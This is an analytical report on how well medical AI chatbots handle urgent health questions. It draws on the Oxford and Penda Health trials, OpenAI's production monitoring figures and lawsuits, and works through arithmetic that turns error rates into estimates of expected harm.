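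A trial with 1,298 people takes months, and developers would much rather test a model on simulated patients. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten scenarios. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and to use lay language. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario.

The simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. They were also far too consistent, with all ten choosing correctly or all ten choosing wrongly in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which people would choose the right course of action, and did not predict which conditions people would name.

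Models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well users would do. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

The same problem would limit triage tests with scripted replies. They would show whether a model asks the right question, but not how often a real person answers it vaguely or picks the wrong part of the advice.

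### Clinicians using AI Consult in Kenya

Clinicians should be better than the public at judging a model's suggestions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this in almost 40,000 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a primary and urgent care company. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

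The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a safety-critical one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic, 57 in all, and the other 49 worked without it. The main comparison ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

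A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The paper gives relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Together these determine the underlying rates:

rate without the tool = 1 / (visits per error avoided × relative reduction).

For diagnosis, this is 1 / (18.1 × 0.16), or about 35%.

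| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These are errors by clinicians, not hallucinations by the model. The reductions are worthwhile, but the physicians judged that about half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29).

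OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis, and Penda staff led the work. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which protects against much of the bias this could cause. The raters also saw only the notes, which is a harder problem. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study notes had a median of 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore come from clinicians recording more of what they already asked patients.

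In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

### The later trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI Consult with patient outcomes as the main measure. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the Gates Foundation funded the trial, the global health nonprofit PATH sponsored it, and the model was again GPT-4o.

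Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure differs from the raw rates because it comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. Adjustment is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish any benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

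The trial also supports the concern about record-keeping. Expert reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as clearly better with the tool, but the researchers found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The uncertainty intervals for some of these outcomes were wide.

Neither study provides much evidence about emergencies. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. In the earlier study, the tool's effect showed no obvious trend with the severity of the case, as judged by physicians. That study included two deaths relevant to urgent care. In one, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently in the background and had raised several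 red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs.

The other patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. AI Consult recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but early in the rollout the alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers judged that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. GPT-4o apparently recognised the danger in both cases, but its warnings did not lead to action. Two cases are too few to show how often the tool would catch such an emergency.

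### Whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes

Clinicians often failed to use good advice. In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the suggestions as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered only 284 of these decisions justified.

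Ignored alerts alone can't account for this. Full refusals and full acceptances totaled 427, so even if all of them were unjustified, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have come from clinicians who followed only part of the advice. A clinician might, for example, order the suggested test but keep the unsafe prescription.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics in which the model made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters. The most common problems were recommending inappropriate medicines and omitting diagnoses that a clinician needed to consider. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, which is about one in 22 of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

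That 59% is lower than the 77% of red alerts that clinicians at least partly followed in the trial. If the two samples are comparable, clinicians were somewhat more wary of harmful advice than of advice in general, but not nearly wary enough to be the main safeguard.

Missing warnings are probably harder to catch than wrong ones, because the clinician sees nothing to question. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable medicine. A green verdict also did not reliably mean that the diagnosis was correct. Physicians found a diagnostic error in about 21% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red.

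The Penda clinicians worked at an ordinary pace, with median visits of 11 to 16 minutes. An emergency doctor with several unstable patients has much less time to check a suggestion, so the 59% may not hold in an emergency department. It could be higher there because doctors are rushed, or lower because they have more training than clinical officers. To measure this, researchers could give clinicians simulated cases with known errors in the model's advice and vary the time allowed. They would also need a group without the model, since clinicians make some of the same mistakes unaided.

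### Whether better models would solve the problem

These trials used old models. The Oxford trial and both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and the other two models in the Oxford trial also date from 2024. GPT-4o did far worse than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's urgent test set. The later Penda trial repeated the earlier test with better outcome measures but the same model, so it doesn't show how a newer generation of models would change the results.

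Better medical knowledge alone would have done little in the Oxford trial. Users' success at naming a relevant condition can be split roughly into three parts:

0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.34.

The first number is how often the models could name a relevant condition when given the full scenario. The second is how much of that ability remained in conversations with users, and the third is how much of what the models mentioned users included in their final answers. If the models had had perfect knowledge and the other two numbers had stayed the same, the result would have risen from 34% to 36%. If users had kept every relevant suggestion they saw, it would have been 69%. This breakdown is approximate because some people knew the answer without the chatbot.

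The advice on what to do had more room for improvement. Llama 3 chose the right course of action for only 49% of the full scenarios, so users who followed it exactly would still have been wrong about half the time. A model that was right 95% of the time would at least give advice worth following.

A newer model might also communicate better, for example by asking whether the headache came on suddenly and by putting "call an ambulance now" in the first line, before any list of causes. Developers can train these skills, but a new release does not automatically improve them. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, did worse than before at seeking context before referral.

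Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would too. Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle in health AI is now putting models into practice, rather than the models themselves. OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper, and a company that sells models has some interest in this conclusion, but Penda's experience supports it fairly well. In the first weeks, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

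The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, though the model stayed the same throughout. The intervals for the two figures overlap, so the change in how clinicians handled alerts is the stronger evidence.

There is therefore little support for the strong claim that better models will fix the communication problem by themselves. A model trained to ask the right questions might still fix much of it. The Oxford results can't settle whether it would, because there are two possible reasons the chatbots' users did no better than the control group. They may have ignored good advice, or they may have followed mediocre advice based on incomplete messages. A model that asked better questions would help in the second case but not much in the first.

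Bean and colleagues published their conversations, so researchers could separate the two by grading the advice each participant received. They could also send the participants' opening messages to a 2026 model and count how often it recommends the right care or asks for the missing detail. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't show how people respond to the new model's answers.

That would require repeating the trial with GPT-4o and a current model side by side. About 390 responses per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in correct decisions, and the original trial had 600. Another group could use the current model with instructions to ask about key symptoms before it gives advice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) similarly compared structured agents with a minimally prompted chatbot, for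 people preparing for a clinic visit. For urgent care, most of the scenarios should be emergencies, including some like the man's chest pain, where the person already has a harmless explanation for the symptoms.

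## Monitoring of real use, and what an error rate says about harm

OpenAI has access to far more urgent medical conversations than any trial could collect, because people have them with ChatGPT every week. The company monitors ChatGPT conversations automatically and has published a few results, but its main figure for health combines emergencies with questions about diets or lab results.

### The 71% fall in flagged health responses

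In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses its monitors flagged for at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The monitored traffic amounts to billions of health messages a week, so chance is very unlikely to explain the fall.

OpenAI gave no starting rate. The closest published levels are in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that covers ChatGPT use in general and compares GPT-5 with older models:

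| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

GPT-4o's error rate on OpenAI's urgent test set was also 20.6%, but that is a coincidence. A 71% fall in the error rate for health responses would leave 3.4% if the rate had started at gpt-5-main's 11.6%, or about 0.6% if it had started at 2%. With a billion replies a week, those rates would mean about 34 million or 6 million flawed replies a week.

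The monitor's accuracy is also unknown, so a fall in the flagged share from 10% to 2.9%, for example, could reflect very different changes in the true error rate. If the monitor caught 80% of flawed replies and wrongly flagged 2% of sound ones for both models, the true error rate fell from about 10.3% to 1.2%, or by 89%. If it raised no false alarms but caught 80% of the old model's flawed replies and only 40% of the new model's subtler ones, the true rate fell from 12.5% to 7.3%, or by 42%. Physicians could narrow this range by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each month.

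The most likely reason for the fall is a better model. GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant for free users in May, within the two months. In OpenAI's offline tests, the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts. That is less than the 71% fall, but the test prompts were deliberately difficult, and a new model may reduce easier errors first.

Changes in what people asked could also have contributed. If the monitor flagged 10% of replies about symptoms and 1% of other health replies, a drop in symptom questions from half of health questions to a fifth would cut the overall rate from 5.5% to 2.8% without any change in the model. A shift that large in two months is improbable. Insurance questions are certainly too few to explain it, at nearly 2 million messages a week out of billions, according to IBTimes UK's *Dr. ChatGPT?*.

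The lack of a separate figure for urgent questions is more serious. If 1% of health replies concerned emergencies, the flagged rate for those replies could have risen from 10% to 30% while adding only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. A monitor for factual errors would also miss a reply that got every fact right but failed to tell the user to seek urgent help.

### Monitoring rare emergencies

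OpenAI has published more about psychiatric emergencies. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates how much an update to GPT-5 reduced inadequate responses in these conversations. OpenAI could presumably make the same estimates for conversations about chest pain, breathlessness and overdoses.

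Rare conversations are hard to find automatically. About 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a monitor detected 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, about 96% of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The post also provides three measures of the same update. These are the reductions in responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted, with the first column calculated from the published compliance scores:

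| Conversations | Automated test | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings. Still, they found the smallest improvement in every row. Physicians who read a sample of health replies from April and June 2026 might also find a smaller improvement than 71%.

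A model can look worse than its predecessor in tests but not in live traffic. OpenAI's card for its August 2026 update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were unsafe 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online experiments. The simulated users were adversarial, so the problem may be rare among real users, but the online monitoring may also have missed it. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

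### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI builds a test from conversations in which users flagged a factual error. In the version it used for GPT-6 Astra, it separately counted replies with any factual error and replies that repeated the flagged error. If the man had flagged the 3,000 mg aspirin dose, and a new model corrected the dose but invented a side effect, its reply would count as containing a factual error but not as repeating the flagged one.

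As OpenAI warns, these rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the set is made up of conversations that users flagged. Suppose 1% of replies contain an error, and users flag one in 20 of those but only one in 2,000 of the correct replies. About half of the flagged conversations will then contain an error, even though 99% of all replies are correct. Many of the same questions will probably be difficult for a newer model too. In its August card, OpenAI gives a similar warning about its high-stakes prompts and its prompts from fact-heavy conversations.

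The method can also exaggerate progress when the flagged conversations include the older model's own failures. Because a model's answers vary, the older model would get some of those questions right on a second attempt, but it would still do worse on them than on other questions of similar difficulty. This gives any successor an advantage. The comparison is fair if both models came after the flagged conversations. OpenAI states only that the conversations came from users of "prior models", so some may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it compared with Astra.

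Emergencies are probably underrepresented in this set. The man could flag the aspirin dose only if he knew the right one, and he might not think of "see a doctor tomorrow" as a factual error. Someone who stays at home with a heart attack may also never return to the conversation.

### Patient cases and incident records

Some of the most detailed public accounts of harm come from lawsuits, so they are allegations. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o told him that his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious and advised him to stay in a recliner until he had had at least 8–10 more episodes. A couple of weeks later, on 13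 July 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs).

If the complaint is accurate, this was an escalation failure. The threshold of 8–10 episodes would also be a hallucination if it has no basis in medical guidance. FindLaw reports that one of Winters's doctors allegedly blamed the embolism on the immobility. To establish harm, a court would need to decide whether the advice caused the clots and whether Winters would have gone to a doctor sooner without it. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News.

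Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports on the second lawsuit, which the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, filed in May 2026. The family alleges that on the day of his overdose, ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement with opioid-like effects, and suggested he could add Benadryl. According to ABC15, the complaint says he was using GPT-4o and had asked how to manage nausea from kratom. Both lawsuits therefore concern a model OpenAI has since replaced, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

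Some users also report that chatbots helped them. Ta Nea's *«ChatGPT μου έσωσες τη ζωή!»* (2026), a Greek news report, describes Bethany Crystal, a consultant in New York whom ChatGPT urged to get immediate care for red spots on her legs. She had immune thrombocytopenia, a dangerous shortage of the blood cells that stop bleeding, and said that without ChatGPT she might not have gone to the emergency department in time. The same article mentions a case report about a 60-year-old man who misinterpreted an answer from ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with toxic sodium bromide. He spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and other psychotic symptoms. Misunderstanding an answer can harm a reader even if a grader would have passed it.

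Nobody can calculate a rate from these stories, because people who recover on their own have no reason to sue and people who die can't report what the chatbot told them. Even 1,000 serious harms a week would be one for every 230,000 people who ask ChatGPT about health, so most doctors might never knowingly see one.

Incident databases don't reliably show how often hallucinations cause harm. OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, and notes that the underlying news article reported no actual harm. A count of such entries would mix injuries with test scores and miss unreported harm. Ta Nea also reports that ECRI, a nonprofit organisation, named the misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI has recorded cases of wrong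 diagnoses and unnecessary tests, but its ranking is a judgement about risk and doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

Independent auditors can send written cases to a chatbot, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, but they can't inspect live conversations without the developer's cooperation. According to Digital Health Insights, those researchers called for independent monitoring as the chatbot changes. US regulation may not provide that monitoring soon. The Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance on some medical decision software and wellness devices the day before ChatGPT Health launched.

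Saurabh Gombar, a clinical instructor at Stanford Health Care, argues in Observer's *What Doctors Really Think of ChatGPT Health and A.I. Medical Advice* (2026) that AI companies should do more to publicise how often an answer may be hallucinated. He co-founded a company that sells clinical decision support, but the demand is reasonable. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI already used a sample resembling real traffic to estimate how often the model would produce forbidden content. It could use the same approach to estimate how often a model misses emergencies.

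### From an error rate to expected harm

An error rate is only one of the numbers needed to estimate harm:

serious harms = people × share with an urgent question × failure rate × share who act on the failed answer × chance of serious harm if they do.

The first number comes from OpenAI, which reports that more than 230 million people ask its models health questions each week. If 1% of them have an urgent question and each gets one answer that matters, that is 2.3 million people a week. The low estimate in the table below assumes that 10% of people who get a failed answer act on it, and that 1% of those who act come to serious harm. The high estimate assumes 50% and 5%.

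| Failure rate | Where it comes from | Failures a week | Serious harms, low | Serious harms, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's urgent set | 9,200 | 9 | 230 |
| 20.6% | GPT-4o on the same set | 474,000 | 474 | 11,800 |
| 52% | ChatGPT Health on four vignettes | 1.2 million | 1,200 | 29,900 |

These numbers are not estimates of what happens each week, because no published failure rate is known to apply to these 2.3 million people. OpenAI measured the first two rates on test conversations that may not resemble what people type in an emergency, and the third comes from two scenarios.

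The 1% is also a guess, though it doesn't seem far too high given OpenAI's mental health figures. IBTimes UK reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million regular users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that alone is 1.2 million people a week, about half of the assumed total. The true share could still easily be 0.3% or 3%.

The number of users is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published five weeks after the June post, raised the figure for weekly users to more than 300 million, which would increase every number in the table by about 30%.

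The failure rates in the table differ by a factor of 130. The assumptions about how people act on the answers and how severe the resulting harm is differ by a factor of 25, and the range of 0.3% to 3% for urgent questions adds another factor of ten. Even if everyone agreed on the failure rate, the estimate of harm would therefore still be uncertain by a factor of 250. Research on how people act on urgent advice could reduce this uncertainty more than another test of the models would. People can't be assumed to act on an answer, since users in the Oxford trial often failed to take up the chatbot's suggestions.

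Multiplying the average failure rate by the average chance of harm can also give the wrong answer, because models may fail most often on the less dangerous cases. Suppose 90% of urgent questions describe obvious emergencies. The model fails on 0.1% of these, and a delay causes serious harm 20% of the time. The other 10% are subtler. The model fails on 3.1% of these, and a delay causes serious harm 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.4%, and the average chance of harm from a delay is 18.2%. Multiplying the two predicts 7.3 serious harms per 10,000 urgent questions if everyone follows the advice, but the correct total is 2.4. The product would be too low if the model failed most often on the more dangerous cases, as ChatGPT Health seemed to do with the asthma patient whose carbon dioxide was raised.

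### Whether a tested rate applies to the service

A vignette test usually contains one message, while the Winters complaint describes several hundred. If each reply had an independent 0.4% chance of failure, a conversation with 200 replies would contain at least one failure 55% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a chatbot that has called a symptom harmless may well do so again. Fewer conversations would then contain a failure, but those that did would contain more of them. OpenAI estimated that its late-2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations, but it reported this under self-harm and suicide, so it is weak evidence about someone who describes dizzy spells for months.

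The model may also change after the test. Someone who used the free version of ChatGPT from March to August 2026 could have had five versions: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, its May and June updates, and the model that replaced it on 6 August. In OpenAI's simulated self-harm conversations, the share of unsafe replies fell from 16.1% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 14.8% after the May update and 3.3% after the June update. If a researcher had tested "GPT-5.5 Instant" in May and published in July, the name would by then have referred to a different version.

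People using the service at the same time may also get different models and ask health questions in different places. When OpenAI launched its wider health features in July 2026, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that, among people with access to the dedicated health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. A test confined to that space, like the one by Ramaswamy and colleagues, would have missed the setting where most of these conversations took place.

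According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), paying users who speak to ChatGPT get GPT-Live-1 by default, and free users get a mini version. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* had warned in January that many people with health questions probably used weaker models, especially by voice. Someone who is holding a choking child or can't see properly is more likely to speak than type, so urgent questions may reach the voice models more often than other health questions do. An error rate measured on typed messages to gpt-5-thinking is little help in estimating how often those spoken questions get wrong answers.

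An average across languages can mislead too. A model that failed on 0.2% of urgent conversations in English and 2.2% in other languages would have an overall error rate of 0.4% on a test where other languages made up a tenth of the conversations. If they made up half of real use, the rate in use would be 1.2%. The harm from an error also depends on local services. OpenAI counted nearly 600,000 health messages a week from US areas more than a 30-minute drive from a hospital, according to IBTimes UK. A missed emergency is probably more dangerous for people in these areas because help takes longer to arrive, and a needless trip to hospital costs them more.

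### Over-triage at scale

The table does not count harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily. Under the same assumptions, 227.7 million of the 230 million people have no urgent question. If a new model wrongly sent an extra 0.1% of them to the emergency department, about 228,000 more people would go each week. Nearly the same number would benefit if the model's rate of missed emergencies fell by ten percentage points.

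A missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary visit, so accepting more unnecessary visits to miss fewer heart attacks could still be worthwhile. But a test that contains only emergencies would not detect the added visits. To measure an increase of 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need tens of thousands of ordinary health questions, which they could practically get from live traffic but not by writing vignettes by hand.

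Press reports have exaggerated the over-triage found so far. RTTNews' *Independent review raises safety concerns over ChatGPT Health feature* states that ChatGPT Health told nearly 65% of people who were not in danger to seek urgent care. Most of that advice was to book an appointment, which takes up doctors' time but doesn't fill emergency departments.

### What people would have done without the chatbot

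The harm calculation blames the chatbot for every failed answer, although some people would have stayed at home anyway. Let w be the share of people with an urgent question who would wait if they had no chatbot, e the chatbot's failure rate, and a the share who follow its advice, good or bad. The chatbot gets some people to seek care who would have waited, and persuades others to wait who would have gone. The difference, as a share of everyone with an urgent question, is

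a × w × (1 − e) − a × (1 − w) × e = a × (w − e).

So the chatbot gets more people into care than it keeps away whenever its failure rate is lower than the share who would have waited. If 40% would have waited and half of all users follow the advice, the weekly effect on the 2.3 million people would be:

| Failure rate | Change in people who seek urgent care |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 455,000 more |
| 20.6% | 223,000 more |
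| 52% | 138,000 fewer |

A failure rate of 20.6% is compatible with a large benefit here, even though it looks alarming by itself. This result depends on people following advice to wait as often as advice to go to the hospital, which is doubtful because someone who dreads a hospital bill may be more willing to wait. If 80% of people followed advice to wait and only 40% followed advice to go, the chatbot would do more harm than good at any failure rate above 25%.

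None of the three failure rates comes with a measurement of w. The value of w would depend on whether people would otherwise have no advice, search the web or call a telephone line staffed by nurses. A chatbot could be better than no advice and worse than the nurses. OpenAI's comparison with answers written by physicians doesn't help much here, because few people have a physician available in an emergency. About 7 in 10 health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

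The Oxford trial found that people using chatbots had no detectable advantage over people using their usual sources in choosing the right course of action, but the models it tested are now old. OpenAI could roughly estimate w for current users by asking a sample of those who describe urgent symptoms what they had planned to do before they consulted the chatbot. The question would come after the chatbot had told them where to get help.
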